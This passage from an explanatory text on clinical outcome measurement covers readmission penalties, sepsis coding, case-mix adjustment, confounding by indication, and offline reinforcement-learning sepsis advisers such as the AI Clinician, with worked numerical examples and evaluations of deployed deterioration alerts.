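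Anghel and colleagues ask clinical teams to record why a value is missing: nobody measured it, the patient didn't need the test, the source system didn't hold it, nobody extracted it, it didn't apply, or the patient was lost to follow-up. For example, a missing lactate result may mean that the patient looked well, or that the patient died before anyone took blood.

### Readmission, and why the dead cannot return

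Readmission within 30 days is a popular endpoint because billing leaves a record of every hospital stay. It is also ambiguous, because a patient may come back either because the first stay went badly or because a nurse telephoned to check on him and learned that he was breathless. If he is readmitted to a different hospital, the readmission won't appear in the first hospital's records.

Even a national program can miss readmissions. The United States penalises hospitals for excess readmissions but calculates the rates only from traditional Medicare, the public insurance for older people, leaving out patients in private Medicare plans. As a result, some hospitals have paid larger penalties than their results justified, according to the University of Michigan's *Missing Medicare data alters hospital penalties, U-M study finds*.

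The more serious difficulty is death. A patient who dies at home on day 5 can never be readmitted, so a simple count treats him as a success. Suppose 800 patients leave the invented hospital alive under each of two versions of the adviser:

| Within 30 days of discharge | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Readmitted | 160 (20%) | 140 (17.5%) |
| Died without readmission | 16 (2%) | 56 (7%) |
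| Alive without readmission | 624 (78%) | 604 (75.5%) |

Readmissions have fallen by an eighth, and 40 more people have died at home. Statisticians call death a competing risk here because a patient who has died can no longer be readmitted.

One solution is to count readmission or death, whichever comes first, as *External Exposome Factors and Adverse Heart Failure Outcomes in the OneFlorida+ Network* does. That gives 176 bad results for the old version and 196 for the new one, which ranks them correctly, but it counts a two-night stay as much as a death, as composite outcomes in heart trials do. Reporting all three rows is better. *Palliative-oriented referral and advanced vulnerability in very old patients* classifies patients this way at each follow-up date.

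### Did US readmission penalties raise deaths from heart failure?

The US Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, announced in 2010, used this endpoint nationwide. From October 2012, it cut payments to hospitals whose 30-day readmission rates for heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia exceeded the national average. Readmissions fell, but critics feared that doctors had begun to turn away patients who needed to be admitted.

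An early study in JAMA Cardiology seemed to confirm the fear. Risk-adjusted death rates from heart failure rose from 7.2% to 8.6% at 30 days and from 31.3% to 36.3% at one year, according to Cardiovascular Business' *New analysis*. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the penalties from everything else that changed in those years, so two larger studies tested whether deaths had risen faster than they were already rising.

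*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) reported that deaths among heart-failure patients rose faster after the program was announced. The study divided 3.2 million heart-failure admissions into four 30-month periods, two before the announcement and two after it. The death rate within 30 days of discharge rose by 0.27 percentage points between the first two periods, by 0.49 points after the announcement and by 0.52 points after the penalties began. The last two increases exceeded the first by 0.22 and 0.25 points, more than chance would easily explain. An increase of 0.25 points means one more death for every 400 patients discharged.

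Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) disagreed in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization*. They followed monthly death rates for 4 million heart-failure admissions from 2006 to 2014 and tested whether the trend changed when the program was announced or when its penalties began. Before adjustment, deaths in the 30 days after discharge rose from 7.4% to 9.2% over the period. The adjusted rate rose by 0.004 percentage points a month before the announcement, 0.010 after it, and 0.006 once the penalties applied. Neither change in slope was statistically significant, and a separate analysis put the start of the rise as early as 2007.

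The two teams used mostly the same insurance records, and their findings differ less than their conclusions. In both studies, deaths after discharge rose faster following the announcement. Khera and colleagues estimate the change at 0.006 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.015, so they can't rule out a harmful effect. But Wadhera and colleagues base their earlier trend on a single change between two periods, which is weak evidence of what would have happened without the announcement.

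The choice of window matters here too. Wadhera and colleagues counted from admission instead of discharge and found no significant increase in deaths within 45 days under the penalties. Deaths after discharge can rise simply because dying patients leave sooner, and over the same years deaths in hospital from heart failure fell from 4.3% to 3.5%. Earlier discharge can't be the whole explanation, since the unadjusted total of deaths in hospital and after discharge still rose from 12.7% to 13.6%. Cardiovascular Business reports that analysts at the commission that advises Congress on Medicare suggested hospitals had stopped admitting the easier cases, so the remaining patients were sicker. Admissions did fall, and the recorded illness of the average patient did increase.

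Later figures are weak evidence against lasting harm. In *Trends in Mortality After Incident Hospitalization for Heart Failure Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, the unadjusted 30-day death rate after a first admission rose from 6.7% in 2008 to 7.4% in 2013, then fell to 6.9% by 2016 while the penalties continued. On balance, the studies don't establish that the program killed people with heart failure, but they don't rule out a small effect. The fall in readmissions can't settle the question, because Wadhera and colleagues found the extra deaths mainly among patients who died without returning to hospital, and these patients are counted as successes when the measure is readmission.

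### Who counts as having sepsis

Every rate so far also needs a denominator, which is hard to find for sepsis. Hospitals give each stay a set of diagnosis codes, mostly for billing. Researchers search either for codes that name sepsis (explicit) or for an infection code combined with a code for a failing organ (implicit).

Both searches miss most patients with sepsis. In *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review*, reviewers who read patients' records found sepsis in 4.1% of hospital patients in Sweden in 2019, while the explicit codes identified it in 1.0% and the wider search in 1.4%. Codes can also show a trend in the wrong direction. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* reports that sepsis rose from 623 to 756 cases per 100,000 people between 2009 and 2018 in clinical data, but appeared to fall by 3% or 4% a year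 in codes from the same period.

In the United States the bias has probably been in the opposite direction, because clinicians have become more aware of sepsis and hospitals receive more money for sicker patients. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* describes evidence that both have led to more diligent coding. Suppose the invented hospital starts to code as sepsis 200 milder cases that it used to record as simple infections, and 10 of those patients die. The death rate drops from 20% (200 of 1,000) to 17.5% (210 of 1,200) without any change in care.

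Changing the definition of sepsis also changes which patients count as having it. Since 2016 the international definition, Sepsis-3, has required an infection with organ dysfunction, which doctors usually measure by a rise in the SOFA score. Earlier definitions relied more on general signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast pulse. A training set that runs from 2012 to 2020 therefore mixes patients labelled under different definitions, unless the developers apply one rule to the original measurements throughout. *Agreement of claims-based methods for identifying sepsis with clinical criteria* points out that the official US measure of sepsis care still identifies patients by discharge codes.

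Codes are also a poor input for a program that gives advice on the first day, because coders often finish them after the patient has left. A model that uses them as inputs is training on information that no doctor had at the bedside. Anghel and colleagues warn that such a model can look much better in testing than it will be in use.

### Twelve systems, ten meanings of deterioration

Hospitals already use AI systems that warn when a patient on an ordinary ward is getting worse. van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems*, compared how the developers of 12 of them had built their models. Between them the developers had used ten different outcomes as labels:

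| Outcome that counted as deterioration | Systems (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 11 |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 9 (one with conditions on the length of stay) |
| Cardiac arrest | 4 |
| Call to the hospital's emergency team | 3 |
| Unplanned move to a step-down unit | 2 |
| Return to theatre, long ventilation, sepsis, or transfer to palliative care | 1 each |

Most developers combined several of these into one yes-or-no label. The period before the event in which a patient counted as deteriorating ranged from 6 to 48 hours across developers.

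Only half of the 12 gave any reason for their choice of outcome. Four cited earlier research. The other reasons were that the outcome allowed earlier prediction, mattered most for patients left too long on a ward, or captured most forms of deterioration. Without a stated reason, a hospital comparing two products can't tell whether one predicts better or merely predicts something easier. This doesn't prove that the outcomes were badly chosen, since developers may have had good reasons that they never published.

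van der Vegt and colleagues list faults in all the common labels. Deaths include patients whom everybody expected to die. Transfers to intensive care depend on the local rules and, presumably, on whether a bed is free. Cardiac arrests are rare, and some hospitals don't record them in a form a computer can read. By the time any of these happens it may be too late to help. A woman who becomes dangerously ill on the ward, gets fluid in time and recovers there has none of them, so her record tells the model that she never deteriorated.

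One system counted a transfer to palliative care as deterioration, while three left palliative admissions out of the training data. The first would have counted the 84-year-old man as a bad result, and the other three would have excluded him.

### Adjusting for how ill the patients were

A hospital that treats sicker patients will have more deaths even if its care is excellent. Case-mix adjustment tries to allow for this. Statisticians fit a model to many hospitals' patients, use it to predict how many deaths a hospital with those patients should have, and then calculate

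adjusted rate = (observed deaths ÷ expected deaths) × overall rate

If a hospital has 200 deaths where the model predicts 180, its ratio of observed to predicted deaths is 1.11. This ratio, usually multiplied by 100, is called the standardised mortality ratio. Multiplying 1.11 by a national death rate of 20% gives the hospital an adjusted rate of 22.2%.

US public measures adjust for age, sex and other illnesses, and large differences remain. For heart failure between 2009 and 2012, adjusted 30-day death rates ran from 6.4% at the best hospital to 17.9% at the worst, according to *National Patterns of Risk-Standardized Mortality and Readmission After Hospitalization*. Some of that spread reflects care. Some must reflect illness that the model couldn't see, because adjustment works only on what somebody recorded. (The same gap causes confounding by indication when sicker patients get different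 treatment.)

Expected deaths also depend on the codes. If the hospital's coders start listing every patient's kidney disease and diabetes, expected deaths may rise from 180 to 210. If the actual number of deaths stays at 200, the adjusted rate then drops from 22.2% to 19.0%, and the hospital moves from worse than average to better than average.

*Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015) tested whether such ratios indicate poor care. Experienced doctors read the records of 100 randomly chosen deaths at each of 34 English hospital trusts and judged that 3.6% had probably been avoidable. Trusts with higher mortality ratios did not have a clearly higher share of avoidable deaths.

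At that rate, about 7 of the hypothetical hospital's 200 sepsis deaths would be avoidable. A hospital with twice as many avoidable deaths would have 207 deaths in total, but chance alone can raise or lower the yearly total by about 25.

Death can still be a useful endpoint for the adviser. The doctors in that study could judge care only by the standards of the day. Before the trial of smaller ventilator breaths, for example, no reviewer would have called a death under large breaths avoidable. Although mortality is a poor way to rank hospitals whose patients differ in unknown ways, it is a much better way to compare two treatments in a randomised trial.

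### When the measure becomes a target

When money or reputation depends on a measure, hospitals change their behavior and the measure becomes a worse guide to care, an effect economists call Goodhart's law. New York, for example, has published hospitals' adjusted sepsis deaths since its 2013 regulations, counting only deaths in hospital. A manager can improve a hospital's position by improving care, but that is slow and uncertain. Arranging more hospice places, coding more mild cases as sepsis and listing more chronic illnesses are quicker, and each can be done honestly.

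Treatment targets can also fail to improve outcomes. In 2015 the US government began to measure whether hospitals gave sepsis patients a fixed set of early tests and treatments. The short-term death rate among patients with suspected sepsis was 20.3% before the measure began and 20.4% after, according to *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* measure and outcomes.

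US regulators judge transplant programs partly by one-year survival, the share of patients still alive a year after the operation. *"It's Very Unethical"*, published by the news organisation ProPublica in 2019, describes a disturbing case at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey, where a man suffered brain damage during a heart transplant and never woke up. ProPublica had recordings of staff meetings in which the program's director, worried about its survival rate, spoke of the need to keep the man alive and of not raising hospice care with his family until a year had passed. If he lived that long, the measure would count him as a success, just as it would a patient who had gone back to work.

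A one-year figure can't distinguish those two patients, and neither can a reward of +1 for being alive on day 90.

### Checks before the data reach the program

The easiest protection is to set the criteria before anyone extracts the data. For the adviser, that means writing down which measurements define sepsis, when day 0 begins, which register to use for deaths, and how the program handles transfers, unmatched patients and people admitted twice. Like the choice of outcome, these rules are easy to change in the system's favor once developers have seen the results.

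Some outcomes also require judgement. A date of death needs no interpretation, but someone has to read the notes to decide whether a vasopressor caused a woman to lose her fingers, or whether she chose comfort care before or after her treatment failed. In blinded adjudication, two clinicians separately apply the written definition without knowing which version of the adviser was used, and a third settles disagreements. Someone must first delete any mention of the adviser's advice from the notes. Blinding reduces bias toward a particular version, but the clinicians still can't assess details that nobody recorded.

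Reading every record would take too long, so the hospital should audit a random sample that includes both patients its search flagged and patients it didn't. Suppose the search labels 1,000 of 21,000 admissions as sepsis, and reviewers confirm 90% of the ones they check. They also read 500 of the other 20,000 records and find sepsis in 10. At that rate, the search has missed about 400 patients, though with such a small sample the true number could be anywhere from 200 to 700.

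Finally, the hospital should keep following patients after the cut-off by making a second request to the death register. *Risk Factors for Long-term Mortality and Patterns of End-of-Life Care* covers 87,581 Americans who survived sepsis and went home with nursing care. Within a year 27.9% had died, half of them more than 119 days after discharge. A 90-day endpoint would have counted that half as survivors. If two versions of the adviser both have 180 deaths by day 90, but one has 200 by day 180 and the other has 240, the version with 240 may only have postponed deaths until after the count.

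## Separating the effect of treatment from the patient's condition

Hospital records don't show directly whether a treatment worked, even if they record every death correctly. Doctors choose treatments partly by how ill a patient is, so the people who received the strongest drugs are often the ones who were most likely to die anyway. Statisticians call this confounding by indication. It can make a helpful treatment look harmful, and a program that learns from the records will then reproduce that error.

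### How a helpful drug can look harmful

In a group of 200 sepsis patients at the invented hospital, half were severely ill on arrival and half were mildly ill. Doctors gave 100 of the 200 an early vasopressor.

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

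Treated patients had a lower death rate than untreated patients among both severe and mild cases. The totals in the bottom row misleadingly suggest that the drug almost doubles the death rate, because 80 of the 100 treated patients were severe cases, compared with 20 of the 100 untreated ones.

The hospital needs to compare the death rate if all 200 patients received the drug with the death rate if none of them did. Inverse probability weighting estimates both rates from the observed patients. It gives each patient a weight of 1 divided by the probability that someone that ill would receive the treatment the patient actually received. Doctors treated 80% of severe cases, so a treated severe patient has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, and an untreated one has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. For mild cases, the weights are reversed.

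With the drug: (32 × 1.25 + 1 × 5) ÷ 200 = 45 ÷ 200 = 22.5%

Without the drug: (10 × 5 + 8 × 1.25) ÷ 200 = 60 ÷ 200 = 30%

The weights make each group represent all 200 patients, half of whom have severe cases, and the drug now appears to lower the death rate by 7.5 percentage points.

The method relies heavily on patients whose treatment was unusual for their condition. Only one treated patient with mild illness died, and the method counts that death as five. If a second had died, the estimated death rate with the drug would have been 25% instead of 22.5%.

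Severity varies by degree, so researchers usually fit a model that estimates each patient's probability of treatment from age, lactate, blood pressure and other measurements. Repeated doses make this harder. A patient's blood pressure at hour 4 influences the second dose, but it is also partly a result of the first. Comparing only patients with the same blood pressure at hour 4 would hide part of the first dose's effect, while ignoring blood pressure would confound the estimate of the second dose's effect. Weighting can deal with both problems by calculating a separate probability for each treatment decision and multiplying the probabilities.

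### When nobody recorded how ill the patient was

Now suppose the record doesn't include severity. Half of the 200 patients were treated, so the program gives each patient a treatment probability of 0.5 and a weight of 2. The estimates are then 66 ÷ 200 = 33% with the drug and 36 ÷ 200 = 18% without it, the same as the misleading totals.

Data from more patients would only make the hospital more certain of a false conclusion. With 200 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the apparent harm runs from about 3 to 27 percentage points. With 200,000 patients and the same pattern, it runs from about 14.6 to 15.4.

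Adjusting for severity can still make a helpful drug look harmful if severity is recorded inaccurately. If the label "severe" or "mild" is wrong for one patient in ten, regardless of treatment or outcome, the weighted death rates are on average 27.4% with the drug and 24.4% without it.

This is why it matters that the doctor didn't record that the 68-year-old woman looked grey. If the doctor started the vasopressor because of how she looked, the program has a record of a patient with ordinary measurements who got a strong drug and did badly. For such cases, Joshi and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, in which researchers calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to change the conclusion. Doctors can then judge whether a factor that strong is plausible.

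Another problem arises when doctors treat all similar patients the same way. If they had treated all 100 severe cases, there would be no untreated severe patients to give extra weight to, and even complete records couldn't show what happens to such patients without the drug. A program would have to extrapolate from people who were less ill.

### Why asthma seemed to protect against pneumonia

A prediction model's output can reflect the effect of treatment even when the model isn't designed to recommend treatment. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known case, a US project in the 1990s that tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that high-risk patients could go to hospital and low-risk patients could go home.

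One of the project's programs produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors knew that pneumonia was dangerous for people with asthma and usually admitted them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The rule correctly predicted what would happen under existing care, but using it to decide who could safely go home might have killed people by taking away the treatment that made their risk low.

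The project's most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for a simpler statistical model. The team decided the network was too risky to use on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but nobody could inspect the network for similar patterns that the rules hadn't revealed.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable type of model on pneumonia records and found the asthma pattern again, along with apparently protective effects of chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. An expert can remove such patterns from a readable model by hand, but only if somebody recognises them as absurd. Deleting asthma from the inputs would be less reliable, since a program could probably learn much the same pattern from prescriptions for inhalers.

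The danger is greater for the sepsis adviser, because it recommends treatment directly. An expert reading its advice may not be able to tell a confounded pattern from a discovery, because its developers hoped it would find doses that doctors wouldn't have chosen.

### The AI Clinician

The adviser has a real predecessor, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. That program learned from past intensive-care records when to give fluids and vasopressors. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* puts the total number of US patients at 96,000. The program learned from one database, MIMIC-III, and the researchers tested it on a larger, independent group.

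Komorowski and colleagues based the reward on survival at 90 days. They first calculated the average return from each treatment doctors had given, on a scale from −100 to +100. They then used policy iteration, which keeps improving the choice of treatment in each state until no change raises the expected return.

Komorowski and colleagues' two main claims were that the treatment chosen by the AI Clinician had, on average, a reliably higher estimated value than the doctors', and that mortality in the independent group was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the program's advice.

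The second claim can be weak evidence, as the 200 patients in the table show. A policy of never giving the vasopressor matches the care of the 100 untreated patients, of whom 18% died, and conflicts with the care of the 100 treated patients, of whom 33% died. This test therefore favors never treating over treating everyone, even though the drug helps both severe and mild cases. The test is informative only after adjustment for everything that led doctors to treat some patients differently.

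Jeter and colleagues (2019) soon objected, in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?*, to judging the program by its averages, and examined the treatment it suggested for individual patients. This is a sensible check because a policy can look good on average even if some of its advice would alarm any doctor.

Gottesman and colleagues raised more general objections in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019). They asked whether a program had all the information doctors had used, how many patients in a large database actually provide evidence about the new policy, and whether the policy would behave sensibly on future patients. Komorowski and colleagues responded to the published reviews in *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, which explains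 their work in more detail.

### A learned preference for too little treatment

Later research found evidence of confounding in this kind of program. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) trained a similar program on 21,189 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. The program chose among 30 combinations of fluid and vasopressor every four hours, and received a reward of +1 if the patient was discharged and −1 if the patient died.

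The program sorted patients into 200 states and did not distinguish between patients in the same state. If a state mixes patients in shock with fairly stable patients, those in shock get more vasopressor and die more often, so the program estimates that vasopressors are harmful for everyone in that state. Liu and colleagues found that this biases the program's advice towards too little treatment.

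When Liu and colleagues grouped patients by the raw measurements, patients in shock typically got much more vasopressor than other patients in the same state. The doctors were evidently acting on differences that the states didn't capture. Liu and colleagues then gave more weight to measurements related to treatment and outcome, and grouped the patients again. In the new states, patients in shock and other patients received much more similar doses.

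This is an improvement, but it can only use what the hospital recorded. The revised program still recommended the highest vasopressor doses less often than doctors had given them. That may be because doctors give too much or because some of the bias remains, and the records aren't enough to tell which.

Liu and colleagues also estimated the value of a policy that never gives vasopressors and always gives the smallest amount of fluid, and found that it was not significantly different from the value of the doctors' own treatment. Many of the recorded periods involved patients who weren't in shock and needed little treatment, which makes the result more plausible. But no intensive-care doctor would accept that withholding vasopressors from everyone works as well as normal care, so the method may well be missing some of the benefit of treatment.

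The same program rejected 69.9% of the doctors' decisions as worse than its own choice, "with 99% confidence". The 99% comes from repeatedly resampling the same records, so it accounts for chance. It doesn't account for confounding, because a sign of illness missing from the original records is also missing from every resample. More usefully, the program marks doses that doctors had rarely or never given to patients in a particular state, where the records provide little or no evidence.

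### Testing a new policy on old records

The first claim for the AI Clinician, that its policy had a higher value than the doctors' treatment, depends on off-policy evaluation. The basic method is importance sampling, which extends the weighting in the first example to a whole series of decisions. For *n* patients,

estimated value = (1 ÷ *n*) × Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*R*ᵢ

*w*ᵢ = Πₜ [*π*₁(*a*ᵢₜ | *s*ᵢₜ) ÷ *π*₀(*a*ᵢₜ | *s*ᵢₜ)]

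Here *R*ᵢ is patient *i*'s total reward, *s*ᵢₜ is the patient's state at decision *t*, and *a*ᵢₜ is the dose given then. The top of the fraction is the probability that the new policy would choose that dose, and the bottom is the probability that doctors would. Σ adds over all patients, and Π multiplies over all of one patient's decisions. Patients whose treatment resembles the new policy's advice get more weight, and a patient who got a dose that the new policy would never give gets zero weight.

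With one decision per patient, the method works well on the 200 patients in the table:

| Policy | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 22.5% |
| Treat severe cases only | 25% |
| What doctors did | 25.5% |
| Treat nobody | 30% |

The policies differ in how much evidence supports them. The estimate for "treat everyone" uses only the 100 treated patients, and the 20 with mild illness carry as much weight in total as the 80 with severe illness. This uneven weighting reduces precision. The effective sample size is (Σ*w*)² ÷ Σ*w*² = 200² ÷ 625 = 64, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 64 equally weighted patients.

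When treatment involves many decisions, very few patients' records can match the new policy throughout. If each record contains 20 decisions and doctors choose the policy's preferred dose 80% of the time at each one, the chance of a complete match is 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. Out of 1,000 patients, about 12 match, and each has a weight of about 87. One more death among those 12 would raise the estimated death rate by nearly 9 percentage points. If doctors agree with the policy only half the time, about one patient in a million matches.

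A database of 96,000 patients may contain very few whose treatment matched a new policy, and the number falls as the policy departs further from normal care. This is a problem because a policy close to normal care has less room to improve on it.

The few patients whose treatment matches the policy may also be unusual. If the policy advises against a vasopressor at each of 20 decisions, the matching patients are mostly people who never needed one. Dividing each patient's outcome by the probability that doctors would choose the treatments the patient received would correct for this, but the true probabilities are unknown. Researchers estimate them from recorded states, and if those states leave out something the doctors saw, the estimate is wrong at every step and the errors multiply.

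Several remedies reduce the instability. Weighted importance sampling divides by the total of the weights instead of by *n*, which keeps one patient from producing an impossible death rate but adds some bias in small samples. Other methods add a model that predicts the outcome under each dose, and they work well if its predictions are good. Developers can also restrict the new policy to doses that doctors give fairly often, which seems the best choice for the adviser. None of these methods corrects for unrecorded severity. Even Joshi and colleagues, who recommend off-policy evaluation, warn that researchers must check how much the result depends on assumptions that may not hold.

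### When to start vasopressin

A more recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (JAMA, 2025), addresses a narrower question. Doctors usually treat septic shock with norepinephrine first and may add a second drug, vasopressin, but they disagree about when to add it. Kalimouttou and colleagues trained a rule for this decision on the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and tested it on about 10,000 others, most of them from other US hospitals.

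The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while doctors did so in 31%. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine (0.20 against 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute). Patients whose doctors had acted as the rule advised were less likely to die in hospital, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

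This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the AI Clinician. A choice between starting one drug now and waiting leaves more comparable patients for each option than a choice among 25 dose combinations. The researchers also adjusted for recorded differences between patients, and the result held in separate databases.

But the rule differs greatly from normal care. At least 56% of patients (87% minus 31%) never got vasopressin although the rule would have started it. Doctors who start a second drug early may also be more attentive in other ways or work in units with more staff. The odds ratio of 0.81 is close enough to 1 that these differences could account for it. Hospitals with the same habits would share the same bias, so agreement between databases is only partly reassuring.

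The VASST trial, published in 2008, randomly assigned 778 patients with septic shock to either low-dose vasopressin or more norepinephrine. By day 28, 35.4% had died with vasopressin and 39.3% with norepinephrine, a difference that chance could explain. The trial didn't compare early with late vasopressin, so it neither confirms nor refutes the learned rule.

Neither this rule nor the AI Clinician appears to have faced a randomised trial with patients' survival as the endpoint. A cheaper first step would be a silent trial, Joshi and colleagues' term for running a program on live data while nobody treating the patients sees its output. They describe one for a model that detected blocked kidneys in infants. Its performance had deteriorated because the patients' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys, and the image format had changed. A silent trial of the sepsis adviser could find faults like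 these and show how often it gives alarming advice. It can't show whether following the advice saves lives, because doctors still choose the doses without seeing it.

### Designing the study as if it were a trial

Some errors in observational studies come from careless comparisons rather than missing data, and a common one involves timing. Suppose 200 patients are equally ill, doctors plan to start half of them on a drug six hours after arrival, and the drug has no effect. In each group of 100, 10 patients die in the first six hours and 10 more die by day 90, so the true death rate is 20% with or without the drug.

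The records, however, count only the 90 patients who lived long enough to get the drug as treated. Of these, 10 died, or 11%. The 10 who died while waiting are counted as untreated, which makes 30 deaths in 110 untreated patients, or 27%. The drug therefore seems to cut the death rate by more than half, even though it has no effect. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because a patient can't die before the drug starts and still count as treated.

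Target trial emulation, which Miguel Hernán and James Robins set out in 2016, guards against mistakes of this kind. Researchers first write the protocol of the randomised trial they would run if they could, including who may enter, which treatments to compare, when follow-up begins and how to analyse the results. They then follow that protocol as closely as the records allow. Eligibility, the choice of treatment and the start of follow-up must all occur at the same time.

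In this example, analysts could start follow-up at hour 6 and include only the patients still alive. Each group then has 90 patients and 10 deaths, and the false benefit disappears. To start at arrival instead, they can count each patient under both plans until the patient's treatment departs from one, and weight the data to account for patients who drop out of each plan.

The sepsis adviser's developers would benefit from writing such a protocol even if they took the analysis no further, because they would have to say what they are comparing. But emulation can't supply the random assignment, so the researchers still have to adjust for the reasons behind the doctors' choices. If one of those reasons isn't in the records, the study's result will be wrong even if the protocol is flawless.

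### Looking for an effect that can't exist

A negative control can reveal this kind of bias. Researchers repeat the analysis on an outcome that the suspected bias would affect but the treatment could not. If they find an "effect", something is wrong with the comparison.

*Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (Jackson et al., 2006) followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over. During the influenza season, vaccinated people were much less likely to die than unvaccinated people, with a relative risk of 0.56. But in the months before the season, when there was hardly any influenza for the vaccine to prevent, the relative risk was even lower, at 0.39. Healthier people were evidently more likely to get vaccinated, and that accounted for at least a large part of the apparent benefit.

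The developers of the sepsis adviser could check their weighting using an event that reflects how ill the patient seemed before the first dose, such as staff calling the family in. The drug can't have caused a call made before it was given. If these calls were still more common in the treated group after weighting, the weighting would have failed to account for something the staff knew.

A failed test is strong evidence of a problem, but it usually doesn't show how large the error in the main result is. A passed test is weaker evidence that there is no problem, because the control may not be sensitive to the bias that matters. For example, calls to the family might depend mostly on age, while the choice of dose depends on how the patient's skin looks. The adviser's developers should run several such tests and report all of them, since it would be easy to keep only the ones that passed.

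### What randomisation adds

Randomly assigning the drug prevents bias from differences in severity, even if nobody recorded severity. With the 200 patients in the first table, a coin toss would put about 50 severe and 50 mild cases in each group, and the death rates would average 22.5% and 30% without any weighting.

Randomisation doesn't correct a badly chosen endpoint, and if one group loses more patients to follow-up, the comparison can become biased again. A doctor who sees an AI system recommend early vasopressors for one patient may also try them on the next, who is in the control group. The two groups then receive similar care, and the trial underestimates the benefit or the harm. Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole wards or hospitals, but then they need many of them, because patients on the same ward share staff and care routines.

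Joshi and colleagues point out that trials are expensive and that even flexible designs may not keep up with changes in the technology. One of their suggestions is "safe micro-randomization". For the adviser, this might mean choosing at random between two doses whenever the doctor considered both acceptable, so that one patient could provide several comparisons. This would suit outcomes that follow quickly, such as a dangerous drop in blood pressure. It would be less informative about survival at 90 days, because one dose out of 20 has little influence on it.

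### Automatic alerts at 11 New Jersey hospitals

These questions arise with a system already in use, the Epic Deterioration Index, a machine-learning score used to identify patients in danger of rapid decline. In a large 2026 study, Thomas Nahass and colleagues evaluated it at 11 hospitals of the RWJBarnabas Health group. Staff use the score to decide which patients to look at, but it doesn't recommend treatment, so its effect on patients depends on what the staff then do.

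*RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes a program that recalculates a patient's EDI score every 15 minutes from 31 items in the patient's record. If the score is above 60, the program sends a message directly to the phones of the rapid response team, critical-care staff who come to the bedside. The program withholds the message if the patient is already getting intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or a sepsis alert in the past six hours.

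The researchers compared high-risk patients before and after the hospitals introduced the system, 23,132 patients in all. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* gives the main results:

| High-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Had a rapid response team called | 25.3% | 37.5% |

After adjustment for risk, the odds of death were 18% lower, an odds ratio of 0.82. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

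From a starting death rate of 23.1%, an 18% reduction in the odds of death would bring the rate to about 19.8%, a reduction of about 14%. The unadjusted figures correspond to a 24% reduction in odds, so the adjustment removed roughly a quarter of the apparent benefit. Judging by what the hospitals recorded, patients in the later period were less ill to begin with, and they may also have been less ill in ways that nobody recorded.

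The study's before-and-after comparison can't prove that the alerts reduced deaths, although Pennic writes that it "proved" this. The same kind of comparison couldn't prove the effect of the US readmission penalties either. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the pilot started at one hospital in May 2023 and that the group adjusted the system as it spread. The hospitals were also adopting Epic's record software more widely around that time, which could have changed both the care and the data. The earlier period probably included part of the pandemic, at least for the first hospital.

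The definition of a high-risk patient could matter too, because it depends on the score. If nurses took and entered vital signs more often, more patients with a brief bad reading would score above 60. Adding these milder cases would lower the death rate without saving anyone, just as coding more mild infections as sepsis does. More hospice referrals would also lower the death rate, because the endpoint was death in hospital.

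The size of the benefit also raises doubt about how it arose. After adjustment, about 12 more of every 100 high-risk stays had a rapid response call, and about 3 fewer ended in death. If the extra calls alone explained the result, one in every three or four would have saved a life, which seems implausibly high. Some of the benefit may have come from earlier calls for patients who would have had one anyway. Rutgers Health quotes a senior author saying the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm", and the researchers attribute it to a combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and messages to the teams.

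Patients who scored just below 60 make a useful comparison group, since they were in the same hospitals in the same years but didn't trigger a message. If deaths fell by a similar proportion among them, a general improvement in care or a change in the patients would be the more likely explanation. If deaths fell only among patients who scored above 60, the messages would be a more plausible cause. The comparison is still imperfect, because the staff training could help patients in both groups.

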